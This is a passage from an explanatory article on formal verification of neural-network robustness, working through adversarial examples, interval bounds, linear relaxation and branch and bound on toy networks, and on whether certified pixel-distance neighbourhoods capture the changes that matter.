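# Pointwise and system-level robustness of neural networks, and the limits of formal verification

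## Neural networks, adversarial examples and proofs about programs

A neural network is pointwise robust at a given input if it gives the same answer everywhere in a stated neighbourhood of that input, for example for a photograph and every slightly altered copy of it. Researchers can prove this property for some networks, using methods borrowed from the mathematical study of computer programs. System-level robustness is the much broader property that a whole system, including its sensors, software and users, keeps meeting its requirements under the disturbances it will face in use. Engineers of safety-critical systems disagree about how much a proof of pointwise robustness contributes to a claim of system-level robustness.

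### Classifiers and ReLU networks

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and picks one label from a fixed set. For a greyscale picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the list has 784 entries, one for the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. Programmers often rescale the scores into percentages that add up to 100 and call the highest one the network's confidence, but a network with 99% confidence isn't guaranteed to be right 99% of the time.

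A chain of layers computes the scores. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the scores mostly favour the right labels. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that most verification methods assume a network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), which is its sum z if z is positive and zero otherwise.

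A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, a and b, and is an adaptation of the sample network used by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*:

- first layer: p = max(0, a + b) and q = max(0, a − b − 1)
- second layer: r = max(0, p + q − 1) and s = max(0, p − q − 1)
- scores: A = r − s + 1 and B = s − 0.5

At the input (0, 0) all four units output zero, so A is 1, B is −0.5, and the answer is class A.

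Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its sum along, or off, when it outputs zero. Once you know which units are on, every "max" drops out of the formulas, leaving linear arithmetic in a and b. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. If a and b both stay between −1 and 1, the small network has just one crease, along the line a + b = 1. Both scores are constant while a + b is below 1, and B rises at a steady slope once it exceeds 1. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which makes sixteen for this one and an enormous number for any network of practical size. That is why, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out, a composition of simple arithmetic operations can still be very hard to verify.

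### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly by changing the image so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They called such altered inputs adversarial examples. To find one, they chose an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network output that label. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

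The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image network, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers raised or lowered every input value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

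Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then shifting every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum will raise it by ε × m × n. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum rises by 7, although no single input has moved by more than the file format can register. To find the right direction for a whole network, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed how the training error responds to each input value, then moved each value by ε in the direction that increases the error. This requires only one calculation, which takes little compute.

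Proving anything about "small" changes requires a definition of "small", and two are common. The maximum distance (L∞ in the mathematical literature) is the largest change to any single input value. The Euclidean distance (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A panda-style change that shifts 100,000 values by 0.007 each has a maximum distance of 0.007 and a Euclidean distance of about 2.2. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures.

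Ordinary testing, such as adding random noise to inputs, is bad at finding adversarial examples. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues experimented with several networks, including one with two hidden layers of 100 units each. This network made no errors on its MNIST training images after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adversarial changes with an average size of only 0.058 raised its error rate to 100%. They describe the adversarial inputs as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

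In one MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on adversarial examples cut the error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But this test covered only one attack with one setting, and a better search might find adversarial examples that it missed. Only a proof could establish that no adversarial example exists within a given distance.

### Proof and testing

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) divides a verification problem into three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system must have, called the specification. The environment model is easy to overlook, but a proof depends on it as much as on the system model. In an example from *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the environment for a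 device driver (software that operates a printer or a disk) might be a model of the operating system. For a controller, it might be a model of the machine under control. If the real operating system or machine departs from the model, the proof no longer applies.

According to *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), verification differs from testing because it is meant to be exhaustive. A test runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the results, while a proof applies to every input the specification covers, even if there are infinitely many.

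The small network above is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose the specification is that it must answer A whenever a and b both lie between −1 and 1. You could try a million points in that square and A would win every time, which is encouraging but leaves infinitely many points untried. The proof takes four steps:

1. The output q is never negative, so r is always at least as large as s.
2. The margin, meaning the winning score minus its rival, is A − B = r − 2s + 1.5. By step 1 it is at least 1.5 − s.
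3. Inside the square a + b is at most 2, so p is at most 2 and s is at most 1.
4. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 everywhere in the square, and A always wins.

Digital images are finite in number, but there are far too many to test one by one. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, a number with 375 digits. An argument about ranges, like the one above, avoids this problem because it does not get longer when the range contains more points.

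### The answers a verifier can return

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs automatically. The field holds an annual competition, and its rules show what a verifier has to work with. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification has a condition on the inputs (for instance, all images within a certain distance of a given one) and a condition on the outputs (the label stays the same). The verifier can return three answers:

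- **Holds.** The verifier has proved the property.
- **Violated.** The verifier has found a counterexample, an input that meets the input condition and breaks the output condition.
- **Unknown.** The verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample, often because it ran out of time.

All three answers are possible for the small network. For the square from −1 to 1, the right answer is "holds". For the larger square from −1.3 to 1.3, the property is false because at the input (1.3, 1.3), score A is 1 and score B is 1.1. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that the property holds can't be checked that way.

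A verifier can return "unknown" for a property that is true. This can happen with interval arithmetic, a technique that takes little compute and pushes whole ranges through the network in place of single numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, describes techniques of this family as executing the network on an infinite set. If a and b again lie between −1 and 1, then p lies between 0 and 2, q between 0 and 1, r between 0 and 2, and s between 0 and 1. From these ranges alone, score A could be as low as 0, if r were 0 while s were 1, and score B could be as high as 0.5, so interval arithmetic cannot rule out a win for B. The four-line proof by hand showed that r can never be smaller than s, but interval arithmetic does not keep track of that relation, so it returns "unknown".

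A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples, and a complete verifier to reach either a proof or a counterexample in finite time for any network. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound.

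An unsound verifier can miss violations and pass an unsafe network, while an incomplete one can raise false alarms or at least leave doubts about safe networks. Meng and colleagues observe that tool builders want soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time, usually have to give up one, and increasingly choose to give up completeness. That seems the right choice for safety work, because a missed violation can hurt someone and a false alarm mostly wastes time. The competition's scoring also penalizes wrong answers much more than inconclusive ones, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and a 150-point deduction for an incorrect answer.

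### Written programs and trained networks

Formal verification has succeeded with conventional software. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) list operating system kernels, cryptographic protocols and drone control software among its successes in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*. But Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

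Part of the reason is that a neural network learns its behaviour in training. The engineers who write a C program decide what each part is for, and a verifier can work from the source code that carries out those decisions. The designers of a machine learning system choose the layers, the training data and the training procedure, so the design determines how the system learns but not what it will learn, a point that *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) takes from an earlier NASA report.

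A trained network is as well defined as any program. Its weights are all in a file, and the small example shows that one can prove things about the function they define. But the file doesn't specify what the network is supposed to do. No weight stands for "this is a pedestrian", and nobody can write down in mathematics which pixel arrays show a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues raise this difficulty when they ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects.

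Pointwise robustness avoids the problem because it can be stated precisely without defining a pedestrian. It requires that whatever label the network gives a particular photograph, it gives the same label to every photograph within a specified distance. This also fits the three-part scheme. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) treats the network as the system, the adversary who alters the input as the environment, and robustness as the specification. This environment leaves out streets, weather and other drivers, and includes only an adversary who may change the numbers in one input by a limited amount.

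A proof of this kind is called a certificate. Bloomfield and colleagues pressed the question, for autonomous vehicles, of what must be added to a certificate about one input before it supports any conclusion about the system in use. The same question applies to an aircraft or an AI assistant. There are four gaps: the neighbourhood may leave out the changes that matter, future inputs will differ from the certified ones, the running code may not compute quite the same function as the network in the proof, and the surrounding system can fail even when the network's answer is stable.

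## What a pointwise robustness certificate proves

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, gave pointwise robustness an exact definition. Take a classifier f, one input x* and a radius ε. The classifier is (x*, ε)-robust if every input x within maximum distance ε of x* gets the same label as x*. In symbols:

f(x) = f(x*) for every x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε

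The pointwise robustness of f at x*, written ρ(f, x*), is the smallest ε at which this fails. Put differently, ρ is the distance from x* to the nearest input with a different answer. (Strictly, ρ is an infimum: every radius below it is safe and every radius above it is not.)

A network with only two ReLUs is enough to show what the definition requires and how a verifier can check it:

- units: h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
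- scores: A = h₁ + 1.5 and B = h₂
- margin of A over B: z = h₁ − h₂ + 1.5

At x* = (1, 0) both units output 1, the margin is 1.5, and the answer is A. If each coordinate may change by at most 0.6, the neighbourhood is a square with x₁ between 0.4 and 1.6 and x₂ between −0.6 and 0.6. The network is robust at x* with radius 0.6 if z stays positive on the whole square.

The definition requires every x near one fixed x* to get the same label as x*, but it doesn't require those x to be robust themselves. For the small network, ρ at (1, 0) is 0.75. The input (1, −0.74) lies within that distance and also gets the answer A, but its own margin is only 0.02 and its ρ is 0.01. Global robustness is a much stronger property that requires the same radius at every input. No classifier that uses two labels on a continuous range of inputs can satisfy it in this plain form, because an input right beside the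 boundary always has a close neighbour with the other label.

The definition also leaves out the correct label. It compares f(x) with f(x*), so a network that reads a handwritten 3 as an 8, and reads every slightly altered copy as an 8 too, is robust at that picture, and a verifier can issue a valid certificate for it. Some later works, such as *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification methods, define local robustness for an input together with its true label. Under that version, the network is not robust at the misread 3 even at radius zero. The two versions agree wherever the network classifies x* correctly, but published percentages depend on which version the researchers used.

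A certificate usually comes with a radius, which may not be the largest possible. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) applies the words "sound" and "complete" to the radius itself. A radius is sound if no input within it gets a different answer, and complete if every larger radius includes an input that does. For the small network at (1, 0), a radius of 0.6 is sound but not complete. In general, a certificate gives a lower bound on ρ.

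### Estimates from attacks

An attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one at distance d, then ρ is at most d, but if it finds nothing, ρ may still be small. In early work on defences, researchers often trained a network on examples from one attack and then measured the improvement with the same attack. Bastani and colleagues suspected that this overstated robustness, and they tested their suspicion on LeNet, a small image network, with MNIST digits.

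They needed a second attack to compare with the search Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. Their attack records which units are on at x* and confines the search to the region where the same units stay on. The network is linear there, so linear programming (a method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints) can find the nearest point where the runner-up label wins. The attack ignores everything outside the region, so its result is also only an upper bound on ρ. On the small network it happens to give the exact value, 0.75.

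Bastani and colleagues then counted the test images for which each attack found an adversarial example within 20 brightness steps out of 255:

| Network | Found by the 2013 attack | Found by linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| After two rounds of training on the 2013 attack's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| After two rounds of training on the linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

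In the second row, the share of vulnerable images fell by a quarter when measured with the attack used in training, but hardly changed when measured with the other attack. The network had overfitted to one way of finding adversarial examples. Goodfellow's one-step attack would have made the network look even more robust, since it found only one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images.

Training on the linear-programming examples did better, but the fall from 7.15% to 5.03% is open to the same suspicion, because training and measurement again used the same attack. Measured with the 2013 attack, the relative improvement was smaller, from 1.32% to 1.12%. The method did little for a 23-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. That network classified 91.31% of test images correctly, but linear programming found adversarial examples for 61.5% of them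 before the extra training and 59.6% after it.

A stronger attack reduces this error without removing it. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and moves back into the neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture of an 8 for which this attack found no misclassified version at radius 0.1, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starts. An exhaustive search of the same neighbourhood found a version that the network classified as a 2.

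*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the result as an arms race, in which every new defence seems to provoke an attack that defeats it. According to *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022), many of the defences that failed had looked successful until someone who knew how they worked designed an attack against them. Certificates were a response to these failures.

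### Interval bounds

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the verifier's task as finding the minimum margin over the neighbourhood. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so many verifiers compute a guaranteed lower bound instead. If the bound is positive, the property holds, but if it is negative, the true minimum could still be positive or negative. For a network with ten labels, the verifier has to bound the margin between the predicted label and each of the other nine.

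The quickest way to get such a number is interval arithmetic. In the version that Gowal and colleagues use, the verifier describes the range of each quantity by a centre and a half-width. For a weighted sum, it applies the weights to the centres and the absolute values of the weights to the half-widths. For a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. On the small network with radius 0.6 this takes four steps:

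1. The inputs have centres 1 and 0, and both have half-width 0.6.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 1 and half-width 1.2, so it lies between −0.2 and 2.2. The difference x₁ − x₂ has the same range.
3. The ReLUs cut off the negative part, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 2.2.
4. The lowest conceivable margin combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 0 − 2.2 + 1.5 = −0.7.

The bound of −0.7 is negative, so it does not prove robustness. Interval arithmetic has again lost the relation between two units, so it allows the combination in step 4, which never occurs. h₂ reaches 2.2 only at the input (1.6, −0.6), where h₁ is 1, so the true margin there is 0.3.

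Some of this loss is easy to avoid. Suppose two scores are h + 1 and h, with h anywhere between 0 and 5. Their ranges overlap, so the ranges alone don't show which score is higher, but subtracting the formulas first gives a margin of exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the network's last layer before they compute any ranges.

The method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so it is fast enough to use during training. Gowal and colleagues added the worst-case scores from interval arithmetic to the quantity that training minimises, and slowly raised the radius from zero. Interval bounds, which are loose for most networks, became tight for the networks trained this way. On MNIST at radius 0.3, 8.05% of test images lacked a proof of correct classification, against 19.32% for the best earlier method. To keep the comparison fair,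 they computed this share with an exact solver rather than with the interval bounds used in training. Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, as well as on the verifier.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter method replaces each ReLU with straight lines, which preserves its dependence on the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN. It first computes the lowest value l and highest value u of the sum t that enters each ReLU. The ReLU needs no approximation if l is at least zero, because it always outputs t, or if u is at most zero, because it always outputs zero.

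The remaining neurons are unstable, meaning that l is below zero and u is above it. For each one, the verifier bounds the ReLU between l and u with two straight lines, one from above and one from below. The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues choose slope 1 when u is at least |l| and slope 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

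Both neurons of the small network are unstable at radius 0.6, with l = −0.2 and u = 2.2. The margin adds h₁ and subtracts h₂, so a lower bound on the margin needs the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂:

1. h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂
2. h₂ ≤ (2.2 / 2.4) × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2), or about 0.917(x₁ − x₂) + 0.183
3. Substituting both lines into the margin gives z ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ + 1.317.
4. The right-hand side is lowest at the corner x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = −0.6, where it is 0.2.

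The margin is therefore at least 0.2 everywhere in the square, which certifies that the network is robust at (1, 0) with radius 0.6. Step 4 doesn't require searching the corners, because the minimum of a linear formula over such a neighbourhood is its value at x* minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, here 1.4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.2. The calculation is the same for an image with thousands of pixels.

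In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer, starting at the output. It replaces the ReLUs of the last hidden layer with lines, expresses the result in terms of the previous layer, and continues until only the inputs remain.

Zhang and colleagues use a binary search to find the largest radius their method can certify. They raise ε if the proof works, lower it if the proof fails, and stop when the steps become small enough. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, the certified radius averaged just under 0.01 over 100 test images, or about two and a half brightness steps out of 255. Each radius certifies the image against only one randomly chosen rival label. The search gives a lower bound on ρ, so the small average could reflect a fragile network or a weak method.

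### Branch and bound

If the radius for the small network grows to 0.7, the sums entering the ReLUs range from −0.4 to 2.4, and the same substitution gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, so the proof fails. The linear formula reaches −0.1 at the input (0.3, −0.7), but the real network has h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 there, so the margin is 0.5 and A still wins. Meng and colleagues warn that a verifier can produce a counterexample that exists only in its simplified model, so someone has to check it against the real network.

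The trouble comes from the gap between the ReLU and its lines, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls relaxation error. Branch and bound removes it by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and considers separately the inputs that turn it on and those that turn it off. In each case the neuron is exactly linear. Splitting h₂ at radius 0.7 gives:

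- **h₂ on.** Here h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and h₁ is still at least x₁ + x₂. The margin is at least 2x₂ + 1.5, which is never below 0.1.
- **h₂ off.** Here h₂ = 0, and h₁ is never negative. The margin is at least 1.5.

Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover the whole square, so the property holds at radius 0.7 after all.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure for larger networks in which the verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases. The verifier deletes a case once its bound is positive and splits it again if the bound is negative. It can also split the input region, though splitting neurons works better when inputs have many dimensions. If a case has no unstable neurons left, finding its minimum is a linear problem with an exact answer, so the method is complete. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

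Splitting both neurons of the small network gives the exact minimum of the margin. At radius 0.6:

- **Both on.** The margin is 2x₂ + 1.5, and its lowest value is 0.3, at x₂ = −0.6.
- **Only h₁ on.** The margin is h₁ + 1.5, so it is at least 1.5.
- **Only h₂ on.** The margin is 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂). For h₁ to be off, x₁ can be no larger than −x₂, which is at most 0.6. So x₁ − x₂ is at most 1.2 and the margin is at least 0.3.
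- **Both off.** This would require a negative x₁, and the square contains none.

The exact minimum is 0.3. For any radius ε below 1, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 1.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.75, so ρ is 0.75. Just beyond that distance, at (1, −0.76), h₁ is 0.24, h₂ is 1.76 and the margin is −0.02, so the answer changes to B.

The choice of neuron affects how much work is left. At radius 0.7, a verifier that split h₁ first would still have a negative bound for the half where h₁ is on, and would have to split h₂ as well. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a verifier can make many such unnecessary splits. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes several rules for choosing. One, BaBSR, scores every unstable neuron with a quick estimate and splits the one with the highest score. Another, Filtered Smart Branching, tries out BaBSR's best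 few candidates before choosing one.

Wang and colleagues fixed a different weakness. In the half where h₁ is on, x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, but earlier line-substitution methods couldn't use that fact and minimised over the whole square. The new method subtracts β × (x₁ + x₂) from the linear formula, where β is any non-negative number. Within the relevant half the subtraction can only lower the formula, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Outside it, x₁ + x₂ is negative, so the subtraction raises the formula at irrelevant inputs such as (0.3, −0.7), which produced the bound of −0.1. With β = 1/7 the bound rises to about −0.04. That isn't enough for a proof here, but the subtraction adds almost no computation, and in a large network the verifier can tune many such β values at once.

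Wang and colleagues reported that branch and bound with this method ran up to a thousand times faster than versions that solved a linear program for every case. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of their tool, still combines line substitution with branch and bound, and Ladner and colleagues list it in first place in the 2026 verification competition.

### "Not proved" and "not robust"

On the small network, the three methods give three different pictures of the same function:

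| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 0.6 | Lower bound at radius 0.7 | Radii it can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.7 | −0.9 | below 0.375 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.2 | −0.1 | below 0.667 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.3 | 0.1 | below 0.75 |

Someone using only interval bounds would certify half the true distance and might wrongly conclude that the network is fragile at radius 0.6. A counterexample proves fragility, but a failed proof is only weak evidence of it.

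Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake measured the same gap on real networks in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). They described each unstable ReLU exactly, using linear constraints and one extra variable that must equal 0 (off) or 1 (on), and gave the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Letting the extra variable take any value between 0 and 1 turns the exact description into a linear relaxation. Most neurons needed no extra variable. In one MNIST network, only about 312 of the 48,064 ReLUs, on average, could be unstable at radius 0.1.

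For a smaller MNIST network, their verifier settled every test image at radius 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues define robustness by the true label, so images that the network misclassifies from the start count as failures. Out of 10,000 images:

- the network misclassified 189 with no alteration at all
- projected gradient descent broke 411, including those 189
- exactly 438 were not robust
- the best earlier certificates had left 582 without a proof

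The attack had missed 27 vulnerable images, and the earlier certificates had failed to prove 144 robust images robust. Both errors grow with the radius. For the same type of network, trained and tested at radius 0.4, the attack gave a failure rate of 39.22%, the earlier certificates gave an upper bound of 62.49%, and the exact rate was 48.98%.

Even a complete verifier sometimes runs out of time. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained an MNIST network with a certificate that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could cause more than 35% test error. Tjeng and colleagues examined a network trained by that method. They showed that it could be made to fail on 14.36% of the images, and proved enough of the others robust to lower the upper bound on the error to 30.81%. About one image in six remained unresolved. Researchers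 normally count such images as failures, as Gowal and colleagues do, so published error rates of this kind may be too high.

On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified radius from incomplete methods was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes certificates in general as rigorous but often conservative.

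Choosing better lines can tighten the bounds only up to a limit. The tightest possible relaxation of a ReLU that considers only its own input and output is the triangle between the upper line and the two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that relaxations of this kind can give, but these did not significantly narrow the gap between certificates and attacks. The same barrier appears in the small network at radius 0.7, where the triangles give a bound of about −0.04 although the true minimum is 0.1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame the barrier with a tighter relaxation that still treats neurons one at a time, and its fast algorithm beat the strongest possible algorithm based on triangles. The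 barrier therefore limits one family of methods, and an unproved property may become provable when the methods improve.

### Attacks that a certificate excludes

The proofs for the small network bound the margin at every point of the square, however someone arrives at that point. A certificate therefore guarantees that no attack confined to the neighbourhood can change the classification, whether it is the 2013 search, the linear-programming attack, projected gradient descent or a method invented later. This holds even if the attacker knows all the weights and has unlimited computing power. The guarantee also covers accidental changes, such as sensor noise, that stay inside the neighbourhood. Raghunathan and colleagues had this in mind when they asked whether certificates could end the arms race.

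For a fixed network and a fixed neighbourhood, a robustness certificate holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. Accuracy measured against known attacks can fall when a better attack appears, but no attack within the certified neighbourhood can push test error above the 35% ceiling that Raghunathan and colleagues certified for their network. Certificates also make defences easier to compare. Bastani and colleagues showed that two attacks can give different estimates of how much a training method has improved robustness. Exact verification avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

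The guarantee applies only to one set of weights, so retraining the network voids it. It also usually assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Randomised smoothing, a statistical alternative, certifies a smoothed version of the network, with a small stated probability of error. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether certified robustness implies security, argues that certification is far from ready for wide use in securing AI, but that it is likely to bring real benefits in high-stakes settings if the research advances.

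Most importantly, the certificate covers only changes within its neighbourhood. An attacker who can lower x₂ by 0.76 can change the small network's answer from A to B, even though the certificate for radius 0.6 is true.

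## Whether the certified neighbourhood covers the changes that matter

The neighbourhood is part of the specification, because someone has to choose it before a verifier can start. The usual choice is every input within a fixed pixel distance of the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain why this is convenient in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If changes below a certain size never alter what a picture shows, one human label covers every picture within that distance, so researchers can count errors on images nobody has looked at.

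The usefulness of a certificate depends on its radius. A radius that is too small leaves out harmless changes that will occur in camera images, such as rain, glare or a slight rotation, while one that is too large requires the same answer for pictures that show different things. For safety work, the choice of radius should start from the hazards of the whole system. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) ask developers to translate real-world concepts into requirements that they can verify. A limit on pixel brightness is often a poor translation of those concepts.

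### Pixel distance and what people see

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a figure by Wang and Bovik (2009) that shows several altered versions of one picture, all at the same Euclidean distance from the original. Some are hard to distinguish from the original, and others look clearly different.

For example, suppose a handwritten 1 is a white vertical stroke on black, 20 pixels high and 2 wide. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and another 20 white, a Euclidean distance of √40, or about 6.3. Adding a white bar at the top left, 8 pixels long and 2 thick, turns the 1 into a 7 but changes only 16 pixels, a distance of 4. Any radius that covers the harmless shift therefore covers the 7. The maximum distance has the same problem, because it is 1 for both changes, and also 1 between an all-black picture and an all-white one.

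Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state the general problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Pixel distances aren't aligned, so a certificate at any radius either leaves some errors possible or forces others. In the example, a network certified at a radius below 4 may still misclassify the shifted 1, while one certified at a radius of 4 or more must classify the 7 as a 1.

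Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because with such a distance you could classify any digit by keeping one labelled example of each class and picking the closest. This rules out an easy distance that works for every change, but a neighbourhood could still describe one kind of change well.

Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise at the same distance was imperceptible. They expect this in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels. They also cite earlier work in which a change of 16 brightness steps out of 255 made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain. In other work they cite, 25 steps reliably fooled people labelling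 CIFAR-10 photographs.

Verifiers currently use radii well below those sizes. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 verification competition, the radius is 2 or 8 steps for CIFAR-10 and a single step for TinyImageNet, a collection of slightly larger photographs. Glare can change a pixel by more than 200 steps. For photographs, then, the certified neighbourhoods are mostly too small, and any radius large enough to include glare would also include pictures of something else.

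### Certificates that guarantee an error

If the true answer changes somewhere inside a certified neighbourhood, the certificate proves that the network gets at least one input wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance and produced it deliberately with MNIST digits. For each test digit, their program looked for the digit of another class that came closest to it after small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit towards that match without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. The program made 100 such pictures, and one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

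Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the digits altered automatically at radius 0.4 and for 88% of those altered by hand. One network tested on these altered digits is certified to classify at least 87% of the MNIST test images correctly under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It matched the original labels on 96% of the automatically altered digits but matched the people's labels on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it matched the people's labels 12% of the time. The 63% and 12% are about what a classifier would score if it ignored every alteration.

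The mathematics behind the 87% is correct, but the certificate counts an answer as right if it matches the original picture's label, even when people no longer see that digit in the altered picture.

Robust training seems to make this worse. Among the automatically generated pictures at radius 0.3 that people gave a new label, an ordinary network gave the same new label to 33%, while a network trained against attacks at that radius gave it to none. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a network can do well on MNIST's test images by relying on shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

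These pictures are artificial, and a radius of 0.4 is very large. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained networks to be robust at such radii. The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that a larger certified radius is always better.

### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

A verifier can also report a violation where a person would see none. Suppose a sloppy 0 also resembles a 6, and the network reads the original as 0 and a slightly altered copy as 6. Both answers are reasonable, but pointwise robustness counts the change as a failure. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. The study ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks at radii of 0.03 and 0.05 and on three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03, using 1,000 images from each dataset.

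The expert could not feasibly inspect thousands of counterexamples, so Afzal and colleagues used a panel of other networks instead, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. If roughly 30% of the panel assigned a label to a picture, that label counted as acceptable, and a counterexample with an acceptable label counted as a false positive. In total, 190 of the 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of the 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. Afzal and colleagues report rates of 6.9% and 1.95%, but these match the results for only one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network.

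The panel was a lenient judge of the verifier. When the researchers checked the counterexamples for one network from each collection by hand, they found false positives in 79 of 695 cases for MNIST, where the panel had found 48, and in 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10, where it had found 12. (They state the MNIST rate as 12.86%, though their counts give 11.4%.)

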